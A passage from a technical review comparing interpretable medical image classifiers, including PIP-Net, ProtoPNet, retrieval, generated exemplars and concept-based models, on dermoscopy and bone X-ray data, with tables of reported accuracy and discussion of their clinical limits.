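| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| **Class score** | | | | **4.5** | **3.2** |

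For each row, the clinician would see a rectangle on the new image marking where the prototype matched, next to a strip of training patches. The strip would typically show the ten patches that activate the prototype most strongly, as *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes.

The malignant score here depends entirely on Prototype 1. If a dermatologist looks at the rectangle and sees only a lens reflection, no evidence for malignancy remains, and the result changes to 0 against 3.2. A weaker match would also reverse the diagnosis, because Prototype 1 contributes less than 3.2 points when its presence score is below 0.64. Prototype 2 has a high weight but is barely present, and removing it would not change the diagnosis.

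The class scores have no fixed upper limit, and one example in the medical study has a score of 271.7. They are not probabilities, so 4.5 against 3.2 does not mean a 58% risk of cancer. To judge whether the margin between two scores is narrow, the clinician needs to know what margins the same model produces on other images, and how often it is wrong at each. Two high scores can be correct for a photograph of a cat beside a dog, and Nauta and colleagues show such cases, but for a single lesion with one diagnosis, two high scores mean that the evidence conflicts.

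As in ProtoPNet, the prototypes have no names, and *Personalized Interpretability* reports that users often find some with no clear meaning. On mammograms, Pathak and colleagues found that only 16 of the 48 prototypes in one PIP-Net model matched an annotated abnormality, and these 16 covered 10 distinct categories. Even a short sheet may therefore have many rows that a doctor cannot interpret.

### What changes from ProtoPNet

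*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) points out that PIP-Net has no prototype vectors to move onto training patches, so it needs no projection step. This simplifies training but weakens the link to earlier cases. ProtoPNet compares new patches with a real earlier one, whereas the software selects PIP-Net's illustrative training patches afterwards and does not use them in the calculation. Chen and colleagues' objection to such examples therefore also applies to PIP-Net.

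The illustrations are fairly consistent. Nauta and colleagues took the ten bird patches that matched each prototype most strongly and measured how often they contained the same body part. In training images, they did so 92% of the time for PIP-Net with ConvNeXt-tiny and 44% for ProtoPNet. But ProtoPNet used ResNet layers, and PIP-Net with ResNet reached 63%, so the newer ConvNeXt layers account for much of the difference. After the first stage alone, the ResNet version reached only 29%, so the label-free losses did not produce consistent prototypes by themselves.

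Developers set only an upper limit, $D$, on the number of prototypes, rather than a number for each class, and training reduces how many are used. On 200 bird species, PIP-Net with ConvNeXt-tiny kept 495 prototypes and was 84.3% accurate, compared with 2,000 prototypes and 79.2% for ProtoPNet. It found about ten relevant prototypes per image, four of them for the predicted class. ProtoPool was slightly more accurate, at 85.5%, with 202 prototypes in total. Readable scoring can still reduce accuracy. On a more varied set of 158 kinds of object, PIP-Net reached 85% while an ordinary ConvNeXt reached 91%, although Nauta and colleagues had not tuned PIP-Net for that set.

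In PIP-Net, a mole-like patch can only raise the benign score, whereas in ProtoPNet it can also lower the melanoma score. With two classes the result may be the same, but PIP-Net's sheet is easier to follow because no row subtracts points. The drawback is that PIP-Net has to find patches that earn points for "normal", whereas a radiologist calls a wrist normal after looking for a fracture and finding none.

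Other readable designs do allow evidence against a class. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) divides a chest X-ray into 64 squares, classifies each separately and averages the results. A square can count for or against a disease, and a coloured map shows both. The model performed almost exactly as well as an ordinary network with the same layers, but it has no prototypes, so the map does not show what a suspicious square resembles.

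### Does PIP-Net abstain on unfamiliar images?

An ordinary softmax classifier must assign its classes probabilities that add up to 100%, even when an image is of a kind it was not trained on. PIP-Net's class scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they are all zero if an image contains none of the prototypes with nonzero weights. The user can take this as the model abstaining. Nauta and colleagues present this as a way to handle images unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs.

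They tested it by setting a threshold for each class so that 95% of familiar images counted as familiar. They then measured how many images from other datasets also passed:

| Model trained on | Pets accepted | Birds accepted | Cars accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | – | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| Birds | 8.1% | – | 1.1% |
| Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | – |

These results are good, but they measure something weaker than abstention, because an image can fall below the threshold and still score well above zero. The evidence for actual zeros is a few pictures in the supplement, where a model trained on cats and dogs gave zero to images without animals and low scores to unfamiliar animals such as a water buffalo.

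The architecture does not guarantee class scores of zero for foreign images. The softmax in each cell must distribute a total of 1 among the prototypes, even if the patch resembles none of them. The class scores stay at zero only if that total goes to prototypes without weight, or is spread so thinly that every presence score falls below 0.1, the threshold below which PIP-Net ignores them. Neither loss trains the network to do this with foreign images, because the training data contains none. The alignment loss may even make it less likely by favouring clear-cut assignments.

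In their medical study, Nauta and colleagues repeated the claim that the scores stay at zero on unfamiliar input, but they reported no test of it on skin or bone models. After they disabled the prototypes tied to one hip X-ray view, about half of the X-rays taken from that view got zero scores. This confirms that a medical PIP-Net can output zeros when people disable the prototypes it relies on, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise unfamiliar images.

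In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tried the test on medical models and could not reproduce the original result. They trained PIP-Nets on ISIC and MURA and gave them bird photographs. The models never abstained and, on average, classified about 65% of the birds as familiar, even with thresholds more favourable than the original 95%.

The two set-ups differed, so this was a test on new data rather than an exact repeat. The original models distinguished 37 kinds of pet, 200 bird species or 196 car models. Baniecki and Biecek's models had only two classes, some of them very mixed. Their "malignant" class combined eight of the nine categories in their ISIC data, including "unknown", which made up a quarter of the test set. A threshold that accepts 95% of such a varied class may have to be low, which would make it accept more bird images. That could explain part of the 65%,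 but not the lack of abstentions, because whether a score is zero does not depend on the threshold.

Insufficient training is an unlikely explanation. Baniecki and Biecek used the original loss weights and trained for 40 epochs instead of 70, but their datasets were larger, so their ISIC models received about 14,000 updates with labels, compared with about 5,600 for the original bird models. On MURA, their ConvNeXt-tiny version was 82.6% accurate, close to the 82.1% in the medical study. They also tested two ResNets but published only a rounded average, so it is unclear whether some versions rejected birds better than others. The result appears as a short remark in a paper about attacks and needs a fuller test, but it is direct evidence about skin and bone models, and it contradicts a claim that the medical study did not support with measurements.

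Hospitals are more likely to encounter unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, such as a knee X-ray sent to a model trained on arms and hands. These may be harder to reject than birds. In the original test, the pet model accepted birds about 14 times as often as cars. Before relying on abstention, a hospital would have to test it on the misdirected images it expects to receive. Until then, it would need a separate check that each image is of the right kind.

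## Similar-image retrieval, generated examples and named clinical features

Part-prototype networks such as ProtoPNet and PIP-Net compare parts of an image with patterns learned in training. A simpler case-based method compares the whole image with an archive of diagnosed images and shows the doctor the closest matches. Other systems generate artificial images for comparison, or first predict the clinical features that dermatologists look for and then use those to make a diagnosis.

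### Retrieving the nearest cases

Retrieval needs only an ordinary classifier and a collection of labelled images. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, trained a convolutional network called ResNet-50 to diagnose dermoscopy images. They then took the output of its last feature layer, which describes each image with 2,048 numbers. For a new lesion with vector $u$, the system calculates the cosine similarity to the vector $v$ of every image in the archive:

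$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 here, and 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The system retrieves the $k$ most similar images and uses the share with each diagnosis as the probability of that diagnosis. If four of five are melanomas and one is a nevus, it puts the probability of melanoma at 80%.

Tschandl and colleagues compared this vote with the network's ordinary softmax output on three collections. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a malignant lesion gets a higher score than a benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

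| Collection | Images | Diagnoses | AUC, vote of 16 images | AUC, softmax | Accuracy, vote of 16 images | Accuracy, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDRA (from a dermoscopy atlas) | 888 | 3 | 0.842 | 0.830 | 74.4% | 73.1% |
| ISIC 2017 | 2,750 | 3 | 0.806 | 0.810 | 75.9% | 70.8% |
| One skin cancer centre | 16,691 | 8 | 0.852 | 0.847 | 62.4% | 64.5% |

The vote ranked lesions about as well as the softmax did, with no statistically significant differences in AUC. Two retrieved images were too few, reducing the AUC to 0.791 when there were eight diagnoses.

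These averages don't show how much the results depend on the number of malignant images needed to raise an alarm. If eight of the 16 images must be malignant, the system catches only 52.3% of the melanomas in EDRA, with a specificity of 89.7%. If four are enough, the sensitivity rises to 84.1% and the specificity falls to 68.1%. A doctor who goes by the majority of the 16 images would therefore miss many cancers. Nevi make up almost two thirds of EDRA, which may be why they often outnumber melanomas even among a melanoma's nearest neighbours.

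Retrieval has a practical advantage when a hospital sees diagnoses that the network never learned. Tschandl and colleagues took two networks trained on three diagnoses and tested them on the collection with eight. Mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality averaged over the diagnoses, was 0.184 and 0.198 with the softmax and about twice as high, 0.368 and 0.403, with retrieval. The softmax can only name the three diagnoses it has outputs for, so it was bound to do badly. Even so, adding labelled cases to an archive is much easier than retraining a network. (MetaOptima Technology, which offers clinicians a retrieval tool, funded the study.)

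### Near in latent space, but alike to a doctor?

Two images can have similar vectors without being clinically alike, because training rewards any feature that separates the labels. Cosine similarity combines all 2,048 numbers into one score, so neither the score nor the images show whether two lesions match because of their pigment network or the lighting. A part-prototype network gives a partial explanation by marking the patch that matched.

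The similarity score by itself is also a poor guide to whether two images share a diagnosis. In Tschandl and colleagues' collections, images with the same diagnosis had an average similarity of 0.667, compared with 0.601 for images with different diagnoses. Labels agree more often among the top-ranked images, which are the ones retrieved, than this small gap suggests, but a doctor still learns very little from being told that a case is "65% similar".

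Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, tried to make the vectors depend more on the lesion. They used HAM10000, a public set of 10,015 dermoscopy images with seven kinds of pigmented lesion. They trained a classifier, computed a heatmap for each image, and then trained the network further with the heatmap as a fourth channel alongside the three colours. Among the six images retrieved for a melanoma, the share that also showed melanoma rose from 49% to 69%. Some of this gain may come from the additional training rather than the heatmaps. For a class that combines actinic keratosis with some early cancers, the share of nearest images with the right label fell from 69% to 59%.

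Gassner and colleagues also asked one dermatologist and eight residents to diagnose 100 images each. After a day's break, the readers diagnosed the same images again, this time rotated by 180 degrees and each shown with six retrieved cases and their labels. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. But the most common label among the six was correct 89.2% of the time, so the average reader would have scored higher by always copying it. The gain therefore doesn't show that readers learned anything from how the cases looked. No one diagnosed the images a second time without the retrieved cases, so the effect of seeing the images twice is unknown.

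### Drawing artificial cases

An archive may not contain a close match, and its images come from other patients, which raises privacy questions. ABELE (Adversarial Black box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars), a post-hoc method that can explain any image classifier, generates new lesion images instead of retrieving them. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (Metta, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a ResNet-50 that classifies ISIC images into eight diagnoses.

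The drawings come from an adversarial autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into 256 numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers back into an image. A third network, the discriminator, pushes the encoder to spread its vectors according to a known distribution, so that new vectors from the same distribution should also decode into plausible lesions. To explain one diagnosis, ABELE works as follows:

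1. The encoder turns the patient's image into a vector.
2. An algorithm makes many variants of this vector, and the discriminator checks that they are plausible.
3. The decoder draws the variants, and the classifier diagnoses each drawing.
4. ABELE fits a small decision tree that predicts these diagnoses from the 256 numbers. The tree provides a rule for keeping the original diagnosis and one or more rules for changing it.
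5. ABELE generates new vectors that satisfy a rule and decodes them. Images that keep the diagnosis are exemplars, and images that change it are counterexemplars.

The doctor sees the original image, four exemplars, one counterexemplar and a heatmap based on pixel-by-pixel differences between the original and the exemplars. The doctor doesn't see the rules, because they would be meaningless to a person. For one nevus, the classification would switch to basal cell carcinoma if the number in position 7 were −1.01 or less.

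That example also shows a limit of the method. The classifier labelled 41% of the variants as nevi, 26% as benign keratosis and 18% as basal cell carcinoma, but none as melanoma. A dermatologist who wants to know how close the mole came to a melanoma diagnosis therefore gets a counterexemplar for a different disease.

With standard training, the autoencoder used to generate lesion images kept producing the same few pictures. Metta and colleagues overcame this largely by starting with images of 7 by 7 pixels and doubling the size until they reached 224 by 224. The remaining reconstruction error ranged from 0.08 for the most common class to 0.24 for the rarest, so the generated images are least accurate for the lesions doctors seldom see.

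An exemplar shows what the classifier treats as a nevus, which may differ from what a nevus looks like. The classifier's balanced accuracy, its average accuracy over the classes, was 83.8% on images held back from the training set but only 48.8% on the official test set. Metta and colleagues suggest that the test set's additional "unknown" category contributed to the drop. If the classifier mislabels a lesion, ABELE will still generate four convincing images that support the wrong label. Metta and colleagues give worked examples and plan an evaluation with doctors but report no results from one, so their paper does not show whether the images help anyone diagnose.

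### Predicting the signs before the disease

None of these pictures comes with a reason in words. A concept bottleneck model provides one by splitting the diagnosis into two steps, which Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, write as

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The first function, $g$, takes the image $x$ and predicts a list of clinical signs $\hat{c}$, such as an atypical pigment network or a blue-whitish veil. The second, $f$, computes the diagnosis $\hat{y}$ from that list alone, usually as a weighted sum. Dermatologists use the seven-point checklist in a similar way. If the model predicts a veil where the doctor sees none, the doctor can change that value and have the model recalculate the diagnosis.

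The drawback of using named clinical features is that someone with training has to label every sign in every training image, and adding a sign later means retraining the model. The dermoscopy dataset Derm7pt has these labels, but the bone X-ray dataset MURA does not.

*Hierarchical Vision Transformer with Prototypes for Interpretable Medical Image Classification* (Gallée, Beer and Götz, 2025) describes HierViT, which adds example cases to the named signs. Like ProtoViT, HierViT is built on a type of network called a transformer. For each sign, a separate layer produces a vector, from which the model predicts the sign's value, such as "absent", "regular" or "irregular". Another part of the network combines all the signs' vectors into a diagnosis.

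Each value of each sign has 16 prototypes. Training moves them towards the vectors of images with that value, and the software illustrates each prototype with the closest training image. The doctor sees the predicted value, the image for the nearest prototype and a heatmap. Unlike a ProtoPNet prototype, each prototype represents a named sign, so the doctor knows in what respect the two lesions should be alike.

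On Derm7pt, which covers seven signs and five diagnoses, HierViT diagnosed 76.5% of the images correctly (95% confidence interval 72.3% to 80.7%), compared with 74.7% for FusionM4Net and 70.4% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. All three models' confidence intervals overlap, so their ranking is uncertain. HierViT's accuracy on the signs ranged from 59.2% for dots and globules to 87.6% for the blue-whitish veil.

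For six of the seven signs, the example case matched the model's prediction at least 96% of the time. For signs of regression, it matched only 69.4% of the time, so almost a third of those examples contradict the text beside them.

A more basic problem is that HierViT doesn't base its diagnosis on the predicted values and prototypes it displays. Its final layers receive the full vectors, which can contain information beyond the predicted values, and don't use the prototypes. Gallée and colleagues tested a stricter version on a set of lung CT scans, in which the nearest prototype replaces each vector before the diagnosis. It rated malignancy to within one point on a five-point scale in 94.4% of cases, compared with 94.8% for the standard version. If the loss were also this small for skin images, there would be little reason to use the standard version.

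### Correcting a sign by hand

Gallée and colleagues tested corrections on the lung scans too, not on Derm7pt. When the model got a sign wrong, they replaced that sign's vector with a typical prototype for the correct value. Accuracy rose from 94.8% to at most 95.6%, and correcting more than three signs brought no further gain. Because the replacements always used the correct value, this is an upper limit on what a doctor's corrections could achieve.

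Correcting the model matters much more in some cases than on average. When the model rated calcification incorrectly, its malignancy rating was acceptable only 52.6% of the time. A doctor who notices that mistake could prevent many wrong malignancy ratings, but needs to know which signs to check first.

### Concepts without new training

Patrício and colleagues tried to avoid both the labelling and the retraining. They first use a vision-language model, which places images and matching phrases close together in one latent space. The model compares the skin image with phrases for the clinical signs and keeps the signs whose similarity to the image is above a threshold. A large language model then receives the names of these signs and answers "nevus" or "melanoma".

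The best combinations had a higher balanced accuracy than a trained concept bottleneck model, by 8% on PH2, 1.5% on Derm7pt and 5% on HAM10000. Adding a solved example, chosen by image retrieval, to the prompt brought balanced accuracy on PH2 to 85.05%. However, each PH2 test set had only 40 images, and such examples didn't raise balanced accuracy on HAM10000.

The hospital doesn't have to train a model, but the method relies on models that others have trained. The best vision-language models had already learned from dermoscopy images, while general ones such as CLIP often labelled melanomas as nevi. A doctor can correct a sign by editing plain text, and when Patrició and colleagues replaced all the predicted signs with the true ones, the diagnoses improved on all three datasets. However, the doctor loses the weighted sum, and although the language model's input is readable, how it gets from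 the signs to "melanoma" is as opaque as in any other large network.

### Two designs from 2026, tested on other organs

*GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), which was tested on chest X-rays, checks doctors' corrections for mistakes. The model has 100 prototypes for each named finding, and a doctor can draw a box on the image to show where a finding is. Before accepting the box, GRAPE averages the similarity to each finding inside it. If another finding scores clearly higher than the one the doctor named, GRAPE displays a warning.

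In simulations on tuberculosis images, the check flagged 85.1% of wrongly labelled boxes but also 16.4% of correct ones. With a stricter setting, it flagged 44.5% of wrongly labelled boxes and 3.4% of correct ones. On a second dataset, with 14 findings instead of three, it flagged about 18% of wrongly labelled boxes at a similar false-alarm rate. A warning shows only that the doctor and the model disagree, and the model may be wrong.

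GRAPE can also add a new finding from a single labelled image, though this reduced the classification score on the second dataset by up to 6.7 percentage points. Khanbayov and colleagues acknowledge that the graph of related findings, which gives GRAPE its name, does not affect the system's output after training.

*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) uses an unchanged foundation model, a network that others have trained on a very large image collection, to turn each image into 196 patch vectors. A clustering algorithm selects 5 to 15 prototypes per class, and the software describes each patch's similarity to them in words such as "low" or "high". Simple rules then classify the patches, and an image counts as abnormal if at least half of its patches are abnormal. On one set of images from inside the digestive tract, the AUC was about 0.99, close to that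 of less interpretable classifiers using the same vectors.

Adapting this method to bone X-rays would require changing the method as well as the images. A hairline fracture occupies only a few patches, so a majority vote could easily miss it. Training also gives every patch the label of its whole image, so healthy bone beside a fracture would be labelled "abnormal".

### Labels, explanations and corrections compared

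| Approach | Labels needed | What the clinician sees | What the clinician can correct | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | One diagnosis per image | Similar earlier cases and their diagnoses | The vote, by discounting a poor match | Skin |
| ABELE | One diagnosis per image | Artificial lesions with the same or another diagnosis, and a heatmap | Nothing in the diagnosis itself | Skin |
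| Concept bottleneck model | Diagnosis and every sign | Named signs | The value of a sign | Skin |
| HierViT | Diagnosis and signs | Named signs, each with an example case and a heatmap | The value of a sign (tested on lungs only) | Skin, lungs |
| Two-step method | None or a few examples, given a suitable pretrained model | Named signs as text | The text | Skin |
| GRAPE | Diagnosis and findings | Named findings with heatmaps | The location of a finding | Chest |
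| Rules on foundation-model features | One diagnosis per image | Rules with example patches | Not tested | Digestive tract |

Named signs are the most useful explanation for a doctor, because the model can use a correction such as "no veil here" but not "these two moles don't look alike". Derm7pt already has the labels needed to train such models for skin. A hospital that wanted the same for bone X-rays would first have to pay radiologists to label fractures, implants and joint wear separately. Retrieval would work with MURA's existing labels, but the nearest abnormal case to a fractured wrist might be a wrist with a metal plate, and a doctor couldn't tell them apart by label because both are marked only "abnormal".

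## Accuracy and learned prototypes on skin lesions and bone X-rays

Researchers test whether prototypes reduce accuracy by training an ordinary network with the same convolutional layers and comparing it with the prototype network on the same images. Several groups have done this for dermoscopy, but hardly anyone has for bone X-rays.

### Melanoma or mole

Correia and colleagues trained versions of ProtoPNet to distinguish melanomas from nevi, with nine prototypes for each class. They trained on 13,904 images from ISIC 2019 and used another 3,479 to choose the best settings. They tested the chosen models on PH2 and Derm7pt, whose images come from other hospitals. For each of five sets of convolutional layers, they compared an ordinary network with three prototype versions.

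In the plain version, prototypes often showed black edges or corners of the photograph. The second version discourages this with a mask loss:

$$L_M = \sum_i \sum_{j:\,p_j \in P_{y_i}} \lVert M_i \odot A_{ij} \rVert$$

The map $A_{ij}$ shows how strongly prototype $j$ matches each point of training image $i$. The mask $M_i$ is 0 on the lesion and 1 everywhere else. Multiplying the two point by point leaves only the matches outside the lesion, which training reduces. An algorithm outlined the lesions for 86% of the masks. For the third version, a person without medical expertise picked 25 good examples per class from the prototypes of earlier models, and an extra loss term pulled the new prototypes towards them.

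With masks, every prototype lay inside the lesion or on its border. With hand-picked examples, at least 80% did. The effect on diagnosis was less consistent, as the share of melanomas caught by the ordinary, plain and masked models shows:

| Convolutional layers | PH2: ordinary | PH2: prototypes | PH2: with masks | Derm7pt: ordinary | Derm7pt: prototypes | Derm7pt: with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
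| ResNet-18 | 45.0% | 60.0% | 57.5% | 51.2% | 58.3% | 51.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 75.0% | 44.8% | 52.0% | 58.7% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 72.5% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 62.3% | 69.4% | 50.8% |
| DenseNet-169 | 42.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 59.5% | 57.1% | 54.4% |
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 56.3% | 46.8% | 62.7% |
| **Average** | 51.5% | 59.0% | 61.0% | 54.8% | 56.7% | 55.6% |

PH2 has only 40 melanomas, so each one changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. With masks, the ResNet-50 model caught 17 more melanomas than the ordinary network, while the EfficientNet-B3 model caught nine fewer. Derm7pt has 252 melanomas, so it is the more reliable test. The masks raised the average there by less than one point.

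The EfficientNet-B3 model also classified fewer lesions in PH2 as melanoma. Its specificity rose from 93.7% to 100% as its sensitivity fell, so a lower threshold might recover some of the missed cases. Correia and colleagues did not report the AUC, which would show whether the model had become worse at ranking lesions or had only traded sensitivity for specificity.

Correia and colleagues concluded that their approach outperforms models that are not interpretable. By balanced accuracy, the models with masks beat the ordinary networks with all five sets of layers on the validation images, with four on PH2 and with three on Derm7pt. The validation result deserves the least weight because they used scores on those same images to choose among 39 combinations of vector length and pooling for each prototype model. An ordinary network has neither setting, so it had fewer chances to score well by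 luck.

The hand-picked examples did not improve accuracy. With three of the five sets of layers, the models that used them did worse than the ordinary network on the validation images. Correia and colleagues suggest that the examples restrict what the model can learn.

For patients, the drop in melanoma detection between datasets matters more than the difference between model types. The models with masks, which kept the prototypes on the lesion, caught 79% to 81% of melanomas on ISIC but only 51% to 63% on Derm7pt. Correia and colleagues note that Derm7pt is much older and differs in image quality.

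### Eight diagnoses instead of two

Clinics also see lesions other than melanomas and nevi. Santiago, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *Global and Local Explanations for Skin Cancer Diagnosis Using Prototypes*, used all eight diagnoses in ISIC 2019, some of which are rare. They argue that ProtoPNet performs poorly on rare diagnoses because most training images belong to other classes. As a result, the separation cost often pushes a rare disease's prototypes away from common patches, but the cluster cost seldom pulls them towards the right ones.

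Their model instead keeps a running average $\bar{f}$ of the vectors assigned to each prototype. When the $n$th vector $f_i$ arrives, the average changes to

$$\bar{f} \leftarrow \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\bar{f} + \frac{1}{n} f_i$$

and a loss term pulls the prototype towards it. The model also has two kinds of prototypes for each diagnosis, ten for patches and ten for whole images. The table compares the balanced accuracy of this joint model with that of other networks using the same layers:

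| Convolutional layers | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 60.3% | 58.9% | 54.6% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 63.7% | 56.0% | 58.9% | 64.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.4% | 49.3% | 68.3% | 66.2% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 73.1% | 46.0% | 74.1% | 73.1% |
| DenseNet-169 | 74.7% | 55.2% | 66.0% | 75.0% |

ProtoPNet scored lower than the ordinary network every time, by 1.4 to 27.1 points. The joint model never scored lower than the ordinary network. When Santiago and colleagues trained the joint model with patch prototypes alone, it scored lower than the ordinary network with three of the five sets of layers, by up to 4.4 points. Whole-image prototypes probably help because signs such as asymmetry do not fit into one patch.

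These results may be somewhat optimistic because they are the best ones on the validation set, which held a fifth of the images, and there was no separate test set. Many prototypes were redundant. Removing those that had the same nearest training image reduced the number of prototypes by 35% on average and lowered the joint model's balanced accuracy by at most one point.

A master's thesis traced part of ProtoPNet's weakness on the same eight diagnoses to duplicates. Cecilia (2023), in *An approach to explainable deep learning for image-based medical diagnosis*, found one diagnosis whose ten prototypes all showed the same image patch. To prevent such duplicates, Cecilia changed the cluster cost, replacing the distance to the nearest prototype with the average distance to all prototypes of the class:

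$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\lvert P_{y_i}\rvert} \sum_{p_j \in P_{y_i}} \min_{z \in \text{patches}(x_i)} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

A change meant to improve the explanations requires each prototype to have a close match among the images of its class. With this change, the diagnosis that had one distinct prototype had eight. The change also raised overall accuracy from 66.6% to 73.9% and increased sensitivity for all eight diagnoses.

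Cecilia also tried Chen and colleagues' automatic check for background prototypes. The check removed only one of 20 prototypes from a model that separated malignant from benign lesions, and it left repeated prototypes in place. Developers who rely on it for skin images may therefore keep prototypes of plain skin or image borders.

### The newest comparison on skin

A comparison from 2026 covers more designs. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, trained each model five times on each of three datasets. HAM10000 and ISIC 2019 contain dermoscopy images, while PAD-UFES-20 contains smartphone photographs. The table shows average balanced accuracy:

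| Model | Prototypes | HAM10000 | ISIC 2019 | PAD-UFES-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 73.5% | 68.0% | 60.0% |
| EfficientNet | No | 75.0% | 70.0% | 61.5% |
| Swin-T | No | 74.2% | 70.8% | 60.8% |
| CausalVAE | No | 76.4% | 71.2% | 63.0% |
| ProtoPNet | Yes | 71.0% | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| Santiago and colleagues' model | Yes | 74.0% | 69.8% | 63.5% |
| PIP-Net | Yes | 74.5% | 71.2% | 60.0% |
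| CausalProto | Yes | 80.5% | 75.0% | 70.0% |

ProtoPNet was 2 to 2.5 points below ResNet-50. PIP-Net was within 1.5 points of the best of the first three networks, a difference no larger than the usual variation between training runs.

On ISIC 2019, Santiago and colleagues found that ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 layers scored 49.3%, 15 points below the ordinary network's 64.4%. Jia and colleagues, who also used ResNet-50 by default, later found a gap of only 2 points, with 66.0% for ProtoPNet and 68.0% for the ordinary network. The ordinary network scored similarly in both studies, so how researchers train ProtoPNet seems to matter more than the design itself. Because both groups had developed a competing model, neither had much reason to maximize ProtoPNet's performance.

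CausalProto, Jia and colleagues' own model, scored highest on all three datasets. One branch represents the lesion and the other its surroundings, such as artefacts in the photograph. Training penalises information that the branches share. For a new image, the model predicts the diagnosis once with each of 50 learned examples of surroundings and averages the predictions, so that no single background can determine the diagnosis.

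This separation explains more of the gain than the prototypes do. Without the penalty for shared information, CausalProto's balanced accuracy on HAM10000 fell from 80.5% to 75.2%, about the level of EfficientNet. CausalVAE, which is also designed to separate the causes of an image but has no prototypes, beat the three standard networks on every dataset. An opaque network trained with CausalProto's method might be just as accurate.

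Jia and colleagues also measured purity, meaning how consistently a prototype matches images of one diagnosis. On HAM10000, purity was 0.52 for ProtoPNet, 0.58 for PIP-Net and 0.82 for CausalProto. But a pure prototype can still show an irrelevant feature if that feature occurs mostly with one diagnosis.

### PIP-Net on moles, hips and ankles

Nauta and colleagues tested PIP-Net on ISIC, MURA and two sets of X-rays from a Dutch hospital group, one with 9,412 hip images and the other with 26,037 ankle images. The ankle labels, "fracture" or "distortion" (a sprain), came from the hospital's administrative codes. For the hips, software also searched the radiologists' reports, and a radiologist checked a sample of 331 studies.

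The study applies the term "sensitivity" to disease-free images. The table uses the term in its usual sense and also includes the accuracy of a program that always gives the more common label.

| Images | Accuracy | Always the common label | Sensitivity | Specificity | Prototypes used | Found per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin (ISIC) | 94.1% | 88.3% | 67.0% | 97.7% | 119 | 13.8 |
| Bones (MURA) | 82.1% | 52.1% | 72.0% | 91.3% | 75 | 7.6 |
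| Hip fracture | 94.0% | 53.9% | 94.9% | 93.2% | 99 | 7.4 |
| Ankle fracture | 77.3% | 58.3% | 76.9% | 77.8% | 29 | 2.5 |

The skin and hip models have almost the same accuracy but very different value to a doctor. The skin model missed 119 of 361 malignant lesions, about one in three. Its accuracy was still 94.1% because most test images were benign and half of the benign training photographs contain coloured stickers that never appear beside malignant lesions.

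Nauta and colleagues call PIP-Net's performance on skin lesions comparable to that of an ordinary classifier, which had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75 in earlier work. They don't say whether "sensitivity" there also refers to benign lesions, so the ordinary classifier caught either 75% or 90% of cancers. PIP-Net caught 67.0% but raised fewer false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity average 82.5% for the ordinary classifier and 82.4% for PIP-Net. The models may therefore be equally good at telling malignant lesions from benign ones and differ only in their thresholds, but PIP-Net's threshold is more dangerous for screening.

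The comparison for MURA, hips and ankles includes no ordinary network, so it is unclear whether interpretability caused the modest result on ankles. Errors in the codes might also have caused it, as might shrinking every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, which can hide a fine crack. Each X-ray also carries the label of its whole study, so some ankle fractures counted as missed may not be visible in that view.

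### What PIP-Net's prototypes showed

In MURA, most of the important prototypes for "abnormal" showed metal, such as plates, screws and shoulder prostheses. Another showed joint disease in a finger. Metal is bright and has sharp edges, and about half of the abnormal studies that Rajpurkar and colleagues reviewed contained it, so detecting metal is an efficient way to predict the label. But doctors rarely need help noticing a steel plate, and its presence is of little use in judging whether there is a new fracture. Nauta and colleagues did not break down the 72.0% by type of finding, so we don't know what share of fractures the model caught.

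The ankle model learned prototypes closer to a radiologist's categories. Its training labels were only "fracture" and "no fracture", yet its most frequent prototype consistently marked Weber type B fractures of the fibula, the most common kind. The same prototype responded more weakly to type C. Another marked the tip of the inner ankle bone, where fractures are also common. An important prototype for "no fracture" marked the joint where the two lower leg bones meet the foot, which makes sense because type B fractures usually end there. It appeared only in front views, and a different prototype covered the same area in side views.

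Nauta and colleagues worked with a trauma surgeon to compare the prototypes with medical knowledge. Their comparison relies on example images, and they do not report how often the type B prototype matched a type B fracture across the whole test set. Other prototypes were less convincing. Some with low weights marked soft tissue at the top of the foot or ankle, with no evident medical meaning. Another linked plaster casts and splints to fractures, but those X-rays came from follow-up visits and should not have been in the dataset.

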